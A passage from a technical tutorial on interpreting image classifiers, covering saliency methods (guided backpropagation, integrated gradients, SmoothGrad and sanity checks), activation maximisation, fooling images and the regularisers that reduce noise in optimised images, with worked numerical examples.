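1. Undo the max pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest activation in each small region. They record the position of each maximum on the way up (a "switch") and put the signal back there.
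2. Apply a ReLU to the signal, which removes its negative values.
3. Convolve the signal with the layer's own kernels, flipped vertically and horizontally.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that the first and third steps are the same in back-propagation, so the two methods differ only at the ReLU. Back-propagation blocks the signal wherever the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass, while the deconvnet blocks it wherever the signal itself is negative. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) combined the two conditions in guided backpropagation, which lets the signal through only where both it and the ReLU's input are positive.

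| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU in the forward pass | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Signal arriving from the layer above | −2 | 4 | 5 |
| Passed on by the gradient | −2 | 0 | 5 |
| Passed on by the deconvnet | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Passed on by guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Only the gradient rule gives true derivatives. The deconvnet lets a signal through unit 2, even though a small change to that unit's input would have no effect. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation both drop the −2 at unit 1, so they hide parts of the image that lower the activation. For example, the function ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) has the gradient (1, −1) at (2, 1), but guided backpropagation gives (1, 0), as if the second input did not matter.

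In a network without pooling, the deconvnet does not use the input image. Applied to |x₁ − x₂|, it sends a signal of 1 through both hidden units and gives (0, 0) for every input, as the expanded weights do. Springenberg and colleagues built a classifier without pooling layers and found that the deconvnet produced no sharp, recognisable structure for the classifier's higher layers. Guided backpropagation produced clean pictures with or without pooling.

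Such pictures can be informative. One unit in the fifth layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network responded strongly to nine image patches that seemed to have little in common, and the deconvnet pictures showed grass in the background of all nine. To check the pictures of some other units, Zeiler and Fergus covered the highlighted region with a grey square, and the units' activity dropped sharply.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

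A true gradient can still miss an important input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although f would be 0 instead of 1 if x were absent. In the same way, a classifier may be so certain of a class that no small change to the object affects the score. Researchers call this saturation.

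The remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any content, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x, then multiplies the average for each input value by the change in that value:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the example above with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the input's change of 2 gives 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the values for all inputs always add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough to approximate the integral.

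But the result depends on the baseline. For |x₁ − x₂| at (2, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives the values (2, −1), so x₁ appears to raise the output. The baseline (0, 3) gives (−1, −1). The output there is 3, and moving either input towards (2, 1) first brings the two closer together, which lowers the output. Both answers are correct for their baselines. A black baseline also assigns zero to every black pixel, even if the object in the image is a black ball.

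A shortcut, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by its pixel's value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as integrated gradients with a baseline of zero and a single step. It does not solve saturation, since it still gives 2 × 0 = 0 in the example.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy a set of reasonable axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) write in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they prove four new versions, each with its own axioms. But the choice of axioms is partly a matter of taste. If a function returns the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), then at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while a rival method from economics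 gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

### Noise and SmoothGrad

Saliency maps are usually speckled, with bright pixels scattered across the image. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that this happens because the derivatives fluctuate with tiny changes to the input, though they note that the speckle could be accurate if the network relies on scattered pixels. To check, they tracked the derivatives for one pixel as they gradually added noise too faint for a person to see. The network's answer stayed correct, but the derivatives changed considerably.

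Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times, computes a map for each noisy copy, and averages the maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · [M(x + g₁) + … + M(x + gₙ)]

Each g is a fresh sample of noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The researchers got the clearest maps when σ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. They inspected 200 random images and found SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients. They judged this by eye because nobody knows what the correct map is.

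*Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that averaging the signed gradients approximates the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network. This no longer holds if one takes absolute values before averaging. The smoothed network can also differ from the real one. For |x₁ − x₂| at (2, 1), noise with σ = 1 shrinks the average gradient from (1, −1) to about (0.52, −0.52), because some noisy copies of the input land on the other side of the kink. With σ = 10 it is about (0.06, −0.06), close to the complete cancellation that spoiled the expanded weights.

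The noisy copies can also contain impossible pixel values, brighter than white or darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) finds that these values add their own noise to almost every SmoothGrad map, in a proportion of up to 12.6%.

Other remedies change the network. Smilkov and colleagues got sharper maps by adding noise to the training images. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that gradients are often sharper and sparser in networks trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. Such maps may be easier to interpret, but they explain a different network from the one that produced the speckled maps.

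### Testing maps on networks with random weights

Sharp saliency maps may not be informative. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks abrupt transitions in an image without using a neural network. The two looked very similar, so the researchers devised two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned.

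The first test replaced the trained weights of the image classifier Inception v3 with random ones, layer by layer from the output layer down to the first. This destroys what the network has learned, so the maps should change. Plain gradient maps did change, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the channels of the last convolutional layer and produces a coarse map of regions. But maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same, even when all the weights were random.

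Integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the values had changed. The rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately when they kept the signs, while the correlation between absolute values stayed much higher. The likely cause is multiplication by the image, since the product of a random gradient and the image still has the image's outline. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that this multiplication makes maps look alike whatever the weights are. They also found that conclusions from images do not apply directly to text.

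For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about how images relate to labels. Its gradient maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and someone could easily mistake the result for a sensible explanation.

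### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that an untrained network can produce these pictures. An example is a convolutional layer with many random kernels, followed by a ReLU and an output unit with random weights. For an image patch y, guided backpropagation adds up only the kernels w for which w·y is positive (so the kernel's neuron is active) and the output unit's weight on that neuron is also positive.

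Each of these kernels splits into a part along y and a part at right angles to it. The parts at right angles point in random directions and average out. The parts along y all point the same way, because w·y is positive. The kernels therefore sum to approximately a copy of the patch, and the copies of all the patches together reproduce the image, regardless of the class. But in the true gradient, the output unit's weights can be positive or negative, so the copies cancel and leave only noise.

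The researchers confirmed this using a photograph of a tabby cat and 256 random kernels. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the gradient and the deconvnet produced noise. When they added max pooling, the deconvnet also produced the cat, because the switches mostly select active neurons. Small kernels matter too, because copying a small patch takes fewer random kernels. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 kernels.

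In a trained network, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet redraw only part of the input image, because the convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges. But the resulting picture still hardly depends on the class. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the classifier VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The saliency map changed a great deal, but the pictures from the other two methods barely did.

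### How these findings stand in 2026

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result of the randomisation test depends on the images used. An image of a single handwritten digit contains nothing else to highlight, so a trained and an untrained network may produce similar maps even if the method is sound. They built tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name whichever object belonged to the first of two groups. Gradient maps and guided backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso when applied to the trained network, but highlighted both photographs when applied to an untrained one. They concluded that the test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other, and may be too weak to rank methods.

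So it is too strong to say that guided backpropagation is "independent of the weights". The result fits Nie and colleagues' theory that trained convolutional layers determine which patches appear. However, Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, not different classes within one network, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that guided backpropagation barely distinguishes between classes.

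Researchers still treat the randomisation test as a minimum requirement. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified the gradient-times-input method to pass it, by computing maps for all labels and letting the labels compete for pixels. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to its new method, and *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) still cites the 2018 finding that attractive maps can fail to reflect the network.

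A map that passes the test depends on the weights, but it may still mark the wrong pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, reviews attempts to measure whether maps mark the right ones. In one benchmark, researchers removed the pixels that a method ranked highest and retrained the network, and several methods did about as well as a random ranking. Other tests remove pixels without retraining, but their results depend on how many pixels researchers remove at a time, what they replace them with, and which class's score they measure. Replacing pixels with a fixed colour can distort the result, because the network then receives images unlike any it was trained on. So researchers can confidently reject some maps, but they have no agreed way to show that a map is correct.

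### One map for one input

Even a perfect saliency map would explain only one input. Zintgraf and colleagues distinguish between showing how a network responds to a specific image and showing what a unit responds to in general. The gradient (1, −1) at the input (2, 1) suggests that the unit responds when x₁ is larger than x₂, but does not show that it responds just as strongly when x₂ is larger. Collecting more gradients would reveal this, but averaging them would not, since (1, −1) and (−1, 1) average to zero. If an image does not activate a ReLU unit, the gradient is zero at every pixel, so the map is blank and does not show what would activate the unit.

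## Activation maximisation: building an input that excites a unit

An input gradient shows how to change an image slightly so that a unit responds more strongly. If we repeat this step, computing the gradient again at each new image, we get an image that excites the unit strongly and may not resemble the one we started from. Erhan and colleagues introduced this method in 2009 and called it activation maximisation. Most feature visualisation since then builds on it.

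### The search, step by step

The problem is to find, among all inputs of a given length, the one with the highest activation:

x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = r

Here h(x) is the unit's activation, and the weights and biases stay frozen. For a first-layer unit the answer is the kernel itself, rescaled to length r. Deeper units have no such formula, so Erhan and colleagues search by gradient ascent:

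1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Compute the input gradient of h at this image.
3. Multiply the gradient by a step size and add it to the image.
4. Rescale the image to length r.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation hardly rises any more.
6. Start again from other random images and compare the results.

They set r to the average length of the images in the dataset, and took h to be the unit's weighted sum plus bias, before the nonlinear function. If h were the output of a ReLU instead, the search could not move away from a starting image that fails to activate the unit. The flat ends of a sigmoid would cause a similar problem.

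The network that computes |x₁ − x₂| shows the search in two dimensions. Take r = 1, a step size of 0.5 and a start at (0.8, 0.6). x₁ is larger than x₂, so the gradient is (1, −1), and each step adds 0.5 to x₁ and subtracts 0.5 from x₂.

| Step | After adding the gradient | After rescaling to length 1 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.20 |
| 1 | (1.30, 0.10) | (1.00, 0.08) | 0.92 |
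| 2 | (1.50, −0.42) | (0.96, −0.27) | 1.23 |
| 3 | (1.46, −0.77) | (0.88, −0.47) | 1.35 |
| 4 | (1.38, −0.97) | (0.82, −0.57) | 1.39 |

The activation approaches √2, or about 1.41, at (0.71, −0.71). Where x₁ > x₂, the output is x₁ − x₂, so this point, a rescaled copy of the weights, is the true maximum.

Starting at (0.6, 0.8), on the other side of the line, leads to (−0.71, 0.71), where the activation is just as high. When different starts give different results, Erhan and colleagues suggest averaging them, keeping the best or displaying them all. Here the average is (0, 0), a blank input that does not excite the unit, and keeping the best means choosing between two equally good results. Displaying both shows that the unit responds to a difference in either direction. The expanded weights missed this entirely, and a single input gradient showed only half of it. However, the first result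 does not indicate that a second exists, and the method has no rule for how many starts are enough.

### Experiments on digits and small patches

Erhan and colleagues tried the method on second- and third-layer units of deep belief networks and stacked denoising autoencoders. Some networks were trained on the 12 by 12 pixel patches of natural photographs described earlier, and others on 2.5 million randomly distorted handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. For each unit, they ran the optimisation from nine random starting points and kept the result with the highest activation.

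To the researchers' surprise, most starting points led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. Some of the third-layer patterns for digits looked like digits, and some of the patterns for photographs looked like corners. The researchers also fed each unit's best pattern to the other units and found that the patterns were mostly specific to the unit they came from. They had already tried limiting the pixels to the range found in real digits, but this made the patterns look worse.

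The researchers compared activation maximisation with summed filters, which recovered less of each pattern, and with sampling. A deep belief network can generate inputs, so one can hold a single unit at 1 and let the network produce digits that go with it. These samples looked like whole digits, whereas the optimised inputs looked more like parts of images. The researchers thought the parts might describe the unit more accurately, since many other units also shape each sample.

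With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the different starts no longer agreed on one pattern. Erhan and colleagues suspected that digits and tiny patches had been unusually simple, and hoped that convolutional networks would cope better with large images. A later survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), reports that different starts often converge to similar images. It treats this as a drawback, because a unit may respond to several kinds of thing and the search may find only one of them. Agreement between starts therefore shows that one pattern is easy to reach, but the unit may still respond to others.

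### Class images

Simonyan and colleagues brought the method to a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, one similar to AlexNet but narrower. They maximised the score S of a class and replaced the fixed length with a penalty:

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

The gradient of this expression is ∂S/∂I − 2λI, so a step of size ε changes the image to

(1 − 2ελ)·I + ε·∂S/∂I

Each step fades the whole image slightly and then adds some of the gradient. The search began at zero, which represents the average training image, and the researchers added that average back at the end. They knew which unit represented each class because the network had learned from labelled photographs. Earlier researchers had applied activation maximisation to a network trained without labels, so they needed a separate set of annotated images to find the right unit.

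Each resulting image combines several aspects of a class's appearance. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, called these images only slightly discernible and added stronger constraints against unnatural patterns. With these constraints, they could guess the class from a set of optimised images in nearly every case.

### Score or probability

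A classifier turns its scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

P_c = exp(S_c) / [exp(S₁) + exp(S₂) + … + exp(S_n)]

Simonyan and colleagues maximised a class's score rather than its probability. They also tried maximising the probability, but the results were less clear. A probability depends only on the differences between scores, so the search can raise it by lowering the other classes' scores. If two classes both score 5, each has a probability of 50%. Raising the first score to 8 makes the first class about 95% likely, but so does lowering the second score to 2, which need not add anything of the first class to the image.

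Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better images from scores, but they offer a second possible reason, which is that softmax makes the search harder. The derivative of the probability is

∂P_c/∂x = P_c · (∂S_c/∂x − Σ P_j ∂S_j/∂x)

In a network with 1,000 classes, a random image may give the chosen class a probability of about 0.001, and the factor P_c then shrinks the gradient a thousandfold. Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes this factor. Nguyen and colleagues report that this works well, while Olah and colleagues found it no better than maximising the probability itself. They may disagree because of how the image was constrained. Nguyen and colleagues used a separate image generator to keep their results realistic, and Olah and colleagues note that probabilities can work well under such a strong constraint. The score remains a common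 choice, for instance in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* by Zhu and Cangelosi (2025).

Maximising the score for one unit may not show what distinguishes it from similar units. An image that maximises the score for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the "impala" unit too, since the two antelopes look alike. To see the difference, Nguyen and colleagues suggest maximising one unit while minimising the other.

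### From one neuron to a whole layer

The same search works for any quantity that has a gradient. Olah and colleagues list the main choices:

| Objective | What the search maximises | What the image tends to show |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | The activation at one position | The preferred pattern, at that position |
| Channel | The activations of one channel at all positions | The preferred pattern, often repeated |
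| Layer | The squares of all activations in a layer, added up | An exaggerated version of what the layer already responds to |
| Class score | The score before softmax | Evidence for the class |
| Class probability | The output of softmax | Evidence for the class and against the others |

One can also maximise the combined activation of a group of neurons. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) adds up the activations of the neurons that contributed to a classifier's decision, builds an image that maximises the sum, and uses the image to produce an explanation in words.

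DeepDream uses the layer objective. It grew out of *Inceptionism*, a 2015 post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, who usually started from a photograph instead of noise. The derivative of a² is 2a times the derivative of a, so a unit with an activation of 3 contributes three times as much to the gradient as an equally sensitive unit with an activation of 1. This creates a feedback loop. If part of a cloud weakly excites units that respond to birds, the first steps make it more bird-like, which makes those units more active and increases their contribution to the next step, until there is a detailed bird in the sky.

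Lower layers added strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers added whole objects. These objects depended on the training images; for example, a network trained mostly on animals filled clouds with animals. They also depended on the photograph, so towers and pagodas tended to appear on horizons. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018), the published code started a small art movement. The layer objective gives researchers a rough idea of how complex a layer's features are, but it does not show which unit is responsible for what.

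### Dataset examples and the argument from causes

An alternative to building an input is to run the network on many real images and look at those that activate a unit most strongly. Erhan and colleagues considered these dataset examples first, but objected that there is no obvious rule for how many to keep or how to combine them, and that only part of each image may matter. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the problem of partial relevance with a photograph of a bird on a branch, from which one cannot tell whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. They add that the collection may lack the most informative images.

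Yosinski and colleagues built a program that lets the user compare each channel's optimised images with the nine training images that excite it most. It shows both beside the network's live activations on webcam video. The nine images for channel 151 in the fifth layer all show human faces, but the channel also responded to the faces of a cat and of lions. Another channel's nine images suggested that it responds to dog faces, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket. The optimised images partly showed this, while the nine training images did not.

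Olah and colleagues argue more generally that optimisation separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely occurs alongside the cause. Their examples come from layer mixed4a of InceptionV1. Going by photographs, unit 6 might detect baseballs, unit 240 animal faces, unit 453 clouds and unit 492 buildings. According to the captions in *Feature Visualization*, the optimised images instead suggest stripes, snouts, fluffiness and sky.

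A two-number example shows why this can work. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x₁), where x₁ is the amount of stripes in an image and x₂ is the amount of grass. If the two are always equal in the photographs, every photograph that excites the unit contains as much grass as stripes. The gradient is (1, 0), so the search adds only stripes, and rescaling the input to length 1 after each step shrinks the grass that was there by chance. With a step size of 0.5, a start at (0.6, 0.8) reaches about (0.99, 0.13) in five steps. Without rescaling, x₂ would stay at 0.8, because the gradient never removes grass.

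The causes of a unit's activation can include things that a person would call coincidences. When Mordvintsev and colleagues built images for the class "dumbbell", the dumbbells came with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the training photographs might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning program output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph, and the program still mentioned a bird. This makes the case much stronger than the optimised images alone would, because it tests the suspected cause in an ordinary picture.

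An input can also cause a response without being what the unit detects, as with the second sensor in the earlier heartbeat example. It therefore helps to separate different claims about a unit, as *Curve Detectors* does for a family of units in InceptionV1. Photographs are enough to show that when a unit responds strongly, a curve is reliably present. To support the claim that the curve itself causes the response, the article uses optimised images, which contain curves, and maps of which parts of an image matter to the response.

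Dataset examples have advantages too. They are real and varied, and they can show what excites a unit weakly or moderately, while optimisation usually gives a single extreme. Olah and colleagues use them to check predictions made from optimised images. An optimised image for one unit in mixed4a looked like the top of a dog's head, but further optimised images suggested that the unit responds to fur texture. The dataset examples broadly supported this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

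Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse the weaknesses of both approaches. If one collects all images above some level of activation, many may lie just above the cut-off, and a small change to the cut-off can replace much of the collection. Optimised images activate the unit strongly but may look like nothing in the real world. Their alternative is to sample from the distribution

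q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(β·s(x))

where p(x) is how likely an image is to occur naturally and s(x) is the unit's activation. With β = 0 this gives ordinary images, and raising β favours images that excite the unit more. An image one activation point higher than another gains a factor of exp(β), so a natural image with a fairly high activation can outweigh an unnatural one with a higher activation. The price is a dependence on a second model, which has to supply p(x).

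### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now apply activation maximisation well beyond the early classifiers. Zhu and Cangelosi used it on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. For the class "ladybug", the images from all four networks had red and black spots. Those from the smallest convolutional network tended to repeat the insect, while the transformer's were more diffuse and lacked clear outlines.

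Many recent studies optimise inputs for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a layer's activations using only a few of its many features. *SALVE* (2025) does this for image classifiers, starting from random noise. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses such optimisation to check features found in a network trained on microscope images of nerve cells derived from people with and without Parkinson's disease. The optimised images showed recognisable structures, such as mitochondria and lysosomes clustered around the nucleus.

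Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. For one feature, the optimised images showed coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The dataset examples shared a composition along the same diagonal but no object or texture, and the diagonal is easy to miss in the photographs alone. The search started from a picture that the model had generated with the feature artificially strengthened, and without that starting picture it produced only noise. *Structured Visual Landscape* (2026) describes a similar case in an early layer of the image network SimCLR, where a unit's top ten images show no notable pattern but generated images look uniform.

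In neuroscience, researchers can test optimised images outside the network that produced them. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) trained a model to predict activity in the human visual cortex from the activations of Inception v3. They optimised images for five brain regions and showed them to two people in a scanner. In each person, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to those made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant for three regions in one person, but only for the face area in the other. When images were made from the predicted responses of one group of four people and tested on a different group of four, three regions responded significantly more to their own images.

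In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied the method to a larger model of this kind but did not test the images on people in a scanner. Maximising one region's predicted activity alone tended to raise many others, so they subtracted the average over the rest of the cortex. For the face area, runs from all five starting points produced shapes like eyes, noses or mouths, although the printed set includes a substitute image, chosen because it was the clearest face they had produced. For an area known to respond to scenes, they got only straight lines. The model predicted a response of 0.34 in the face area for the best optimised image and 0.08 for a portrait photograph. This comparison used only one photograph, but it shows that an image can excite a model's face area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face while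 looking much less like a face.

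## Why optimised images fill with noise, and the constraints that remove it

Without further constraints, activation maximisation often produces images that people can't recognise. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues shows this by maximising the "bell pepper" score of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. Starting from a random image, plain gradient ascent soon reaches an image that the network labels "bell pepper" but that looks like coloured noise to a person. According to *Feature Visualization*, carefully tuning the step size does not help. A long search usually adds some of what the unit detects, but the image is still mostly noise.

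Researchers call this static high-frequency noise. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each a set of soft stripes with its own width and direction. Wide stripes (low frequencies) make up the broad areas of light and dark, while narrow stripes (high frequencies) make up edges, fine texture and speckle. Photographs get most of their contrast from low frequencies, but unconstrained optimised images have far too much of the high ones. Yosinski and colleagues list two further faults: a few pixels with extreme values, and copies of one motif scattered without overall structure.

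### Adversarial examples and fooling images

The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, and gradient ascent can produce both. If it starts from a photograph of a school bus and increases the "ostrich" score, a change too small to notice can make the network classify the photograph as an ostrich. The same process starting from a random image produces static with a high "ostrich" score.

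Optimised images fill with noise partly because they have so many pixels. A CaffeNet image has 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 values. Near any given image the score is roughly linear, so many tiny changes add up. Suppose the derivatives have an average size of 0.0001 per brightness level. Changing every value by one level out of 255, in whichever direction raises the score, then adds about 15 to it. If the other scores stay the same, softmax multiplies the odds of the class by more than three million. Neighbouring pixels need not change in the same direction, so the combined change looks like noise.

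In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) bred images with an evolutionary algorithm, which alters images at random and keeps those that raise the network's confidence. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations, although the images looked like static. AlexNet was harder to fool in this way. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was 21.59%, though 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image with at least 99%.

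They had more success with a program that draws regular patterns, such as symmetric or repeating shapes. After 5,000 generations the median confidence was 88.11%, about the same as for photographs. Few people would guess the classes of these images, but many contain hints of them, such as red stitching on white in the "baseball" and orange on blue in the "starfish". Gradient ascent also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence. Adding a penalty made them easier to recognise but slightly lowered the confidence.

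Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to what a classifier learns. It estimates p(y|x), the probability of a class y given an image x, and so divides the space of possible images among its classes. Photographs fill only a tiny part of that space, so an image can lie deep inside the "starfish" region and still be far from every photograph of a starfish. A model that also estimated p(x), the probability of the image itself, could give less weight to its classification of such an image.

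The researchers added the fooling images to the training set as a separate class, retrained the networks and bred new images. For the digit classifier, 15 rounds of this made no difference. For the ImageNet classifier, median confidence on the fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of drawing program into the "fooling" class, because it had partly learned to recognise the program's style.

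Some fooling images also fool a network they were not made for. AlexNet gave 20.7% of the images bred for GoogLeNet the same label as GoogLeNet did, while random guessing among 1,000 classes would match 0.1% of them. Some of these patterns therefore reflect what networks in general learn from the photographs.

### Checkerboards from strides and pooling

The design of convolutional networks also adds noise. Many layers move their kernel several pixels at a time, a distance called the stride. AlexNet's first layer has 11-pixel-wide kernels and a stride of 4, so three of every four pixels along a row lie in three overlapping patches, and the fourth lies in two. In two dimensions, a pixel belongs to nine, six or four patches, depending on its position.

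Each pixel's gradient is the sum of contributions from every patch that contains it, so some pixels tend to get larger derivatives than their neighbours for reasons unrelated to the image. This produces a grid that repeats every four pixels. Max pooling has a similar effect because it passes the whole gradient to the position with the largest activation. Gradient ascent adds these patterns to the image at every step.

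*Feature Visualization* says that strides and pooling are an important part of the explanation for the noise, but that it is not fully understood. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder turns into pixels. When Szokalski and Modrzejewski adapted the method to this model, they optimised the compressed version directly because backpropagating through the decoder was about ten times slower and its convolutional layers would have added more checkerboard patterns.

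### Penalties and blurring

The usual remedy subtracts a penalty R(x), the regulariser, from the activation a(x):

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. Yosinski and colleagues use a more general form, in which an operation r cleans up the image after every step of size η:

x ← r(x + η · ∂a/∂x)

This form also allows operations that are not the gradient of any penalty, such as setting the faintest pixels to zero.

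The mildest constraint is L2 decay, the penalty on squared length that Simonyan and colleagues used for their class images. It prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating the image, but it cannot remove noise because it ignores how the pixels are arranged. For example, the pixel rows (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) both have a squared length of 4, so they get the same penalty.

Total variation does depend on the arrangement. It adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, here for an image of height H and width W:

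R(x) = (1/HW) · Σ (|xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ| + |xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ|)

In the example, the differences add up to 6 for the alternating row and 2 for the row with a single edge, so the penalty steers the search towards the smoother row. But the penalty applies to real detail as well as noise. If the unit detects narrow stripes, the alternating row is the correct result, yet it still receives the larger penalty.

Blurring the image slightly after each step has much the same effect. A blur multiplies the strength z of each wave pattern by a factor g between 0 and 1, and g is smaller for narrower stripes. A gradient step of size ε on the penalty c·|z|² multiplies z by 1 − 2εc, so the two are equivalent when c = (1 − g)/(2ε). Blurring is therefore a length penalty that is stronger for narrower stripes, and it too weakens genuine edges. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but leaves strong edges alone,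 reduces this damage. Yosinski and colleagues blurred only once every few steps to save time, since several narrow blurs have the same effect as one wide blur.

None of these penalties prevents scattered copies of the same motif. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) addressed this with a five-phase schedule that favours changes near the centre of the image. It reports far fewer duplicated fragments, and often a single centred object by the end of the third phase. The picture looks more natural, but it may hide how the unit responds to repetition. When Nguyen and colleagues erased repeated elements from their fooling images, the network's confidence often fell slightly, which suggests that the copies had been raising it.

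### Random shifts, rotations and scalings

Another remedy requires the image to go on exciting the unit after small changes. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a random amount τ, so that over many steps the search maximises an average:

x* = argmax E[a(τ(x))]

Fine patterns score low under this objective. Suppose a unit has eight weights in a row, alternating between 1 and −1, and the image is an alternating pattern that matches them. The weighted sum is 8. If the pattern moves by one pixel, every value lines up with a weight of the opposite sign, and the sum drops to −8. If the unit instead has four weights of 1 followed by four of −1, and the image is a repeating pattern that matches those, the same shift lowers the sum only from 8 to 4. The average sum over shifts of −1, 0 and 1 pixels is about 5.3 for the broad pattern and −2.7 for the fine one.

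Shifting the image also moves it relative to the network's grid of patches, so the checkerboards in the gradient fall on different pixels at each step and partly average out. *Feature Visualization* finds that even small transformations work very well, especially when combined with a remedy for high frequencies.

The disadvantage is that exact position, angle or size may be part of what the unit detects. An image optimised to activate the unit even when rotated by five degrees cannot show whether the unit tolerates only one degree of rotation.

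### Changing the path of the search but not the objective

Blurring the gradient instead of the image slows the growth of fine stripes without removing them, so they can still build up if the gradient keeps pushing towards them. *Feature Visualization* explains this as preconditioning, which means running the same search in different coordinates.

Write the image as x = Az, where z is a list of new coordinates and A is a reversible table that converts them to pixels. If g is the input gradient with respect to the pixels, the gradient with respect to z is Aᵀg, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. A step of ε·Aᵀg in the new coordinates changes the image by

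ε·AAᵀg

To a first approximation, the activation then rises by g·(ε·AAᵀg) = ε‖Aᵀg‖². This is positive unless g is zero, so every sufficiently small step still increases the activation, and the search can stop only where the ordinary search could. Each image has the same activation as before, so the images that maximise it are also the same. A total variation penalty, by contrast, changes each image's score and so moves the maximum.

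The path still matters because a deep network has many local maxima, and the direction of the early steps helps determine which one the search reaches. Suppose that at some image the activation rises at a rate of 1 for broad shading and 2 for fine noise. An ordinary step adds twice as much noise as shading. If the new coordinates weight noise by a tenth, the step adds 100 times less noise, because A appears twice in the formula. It then adds 0.02 units of noise for every unit of shading.

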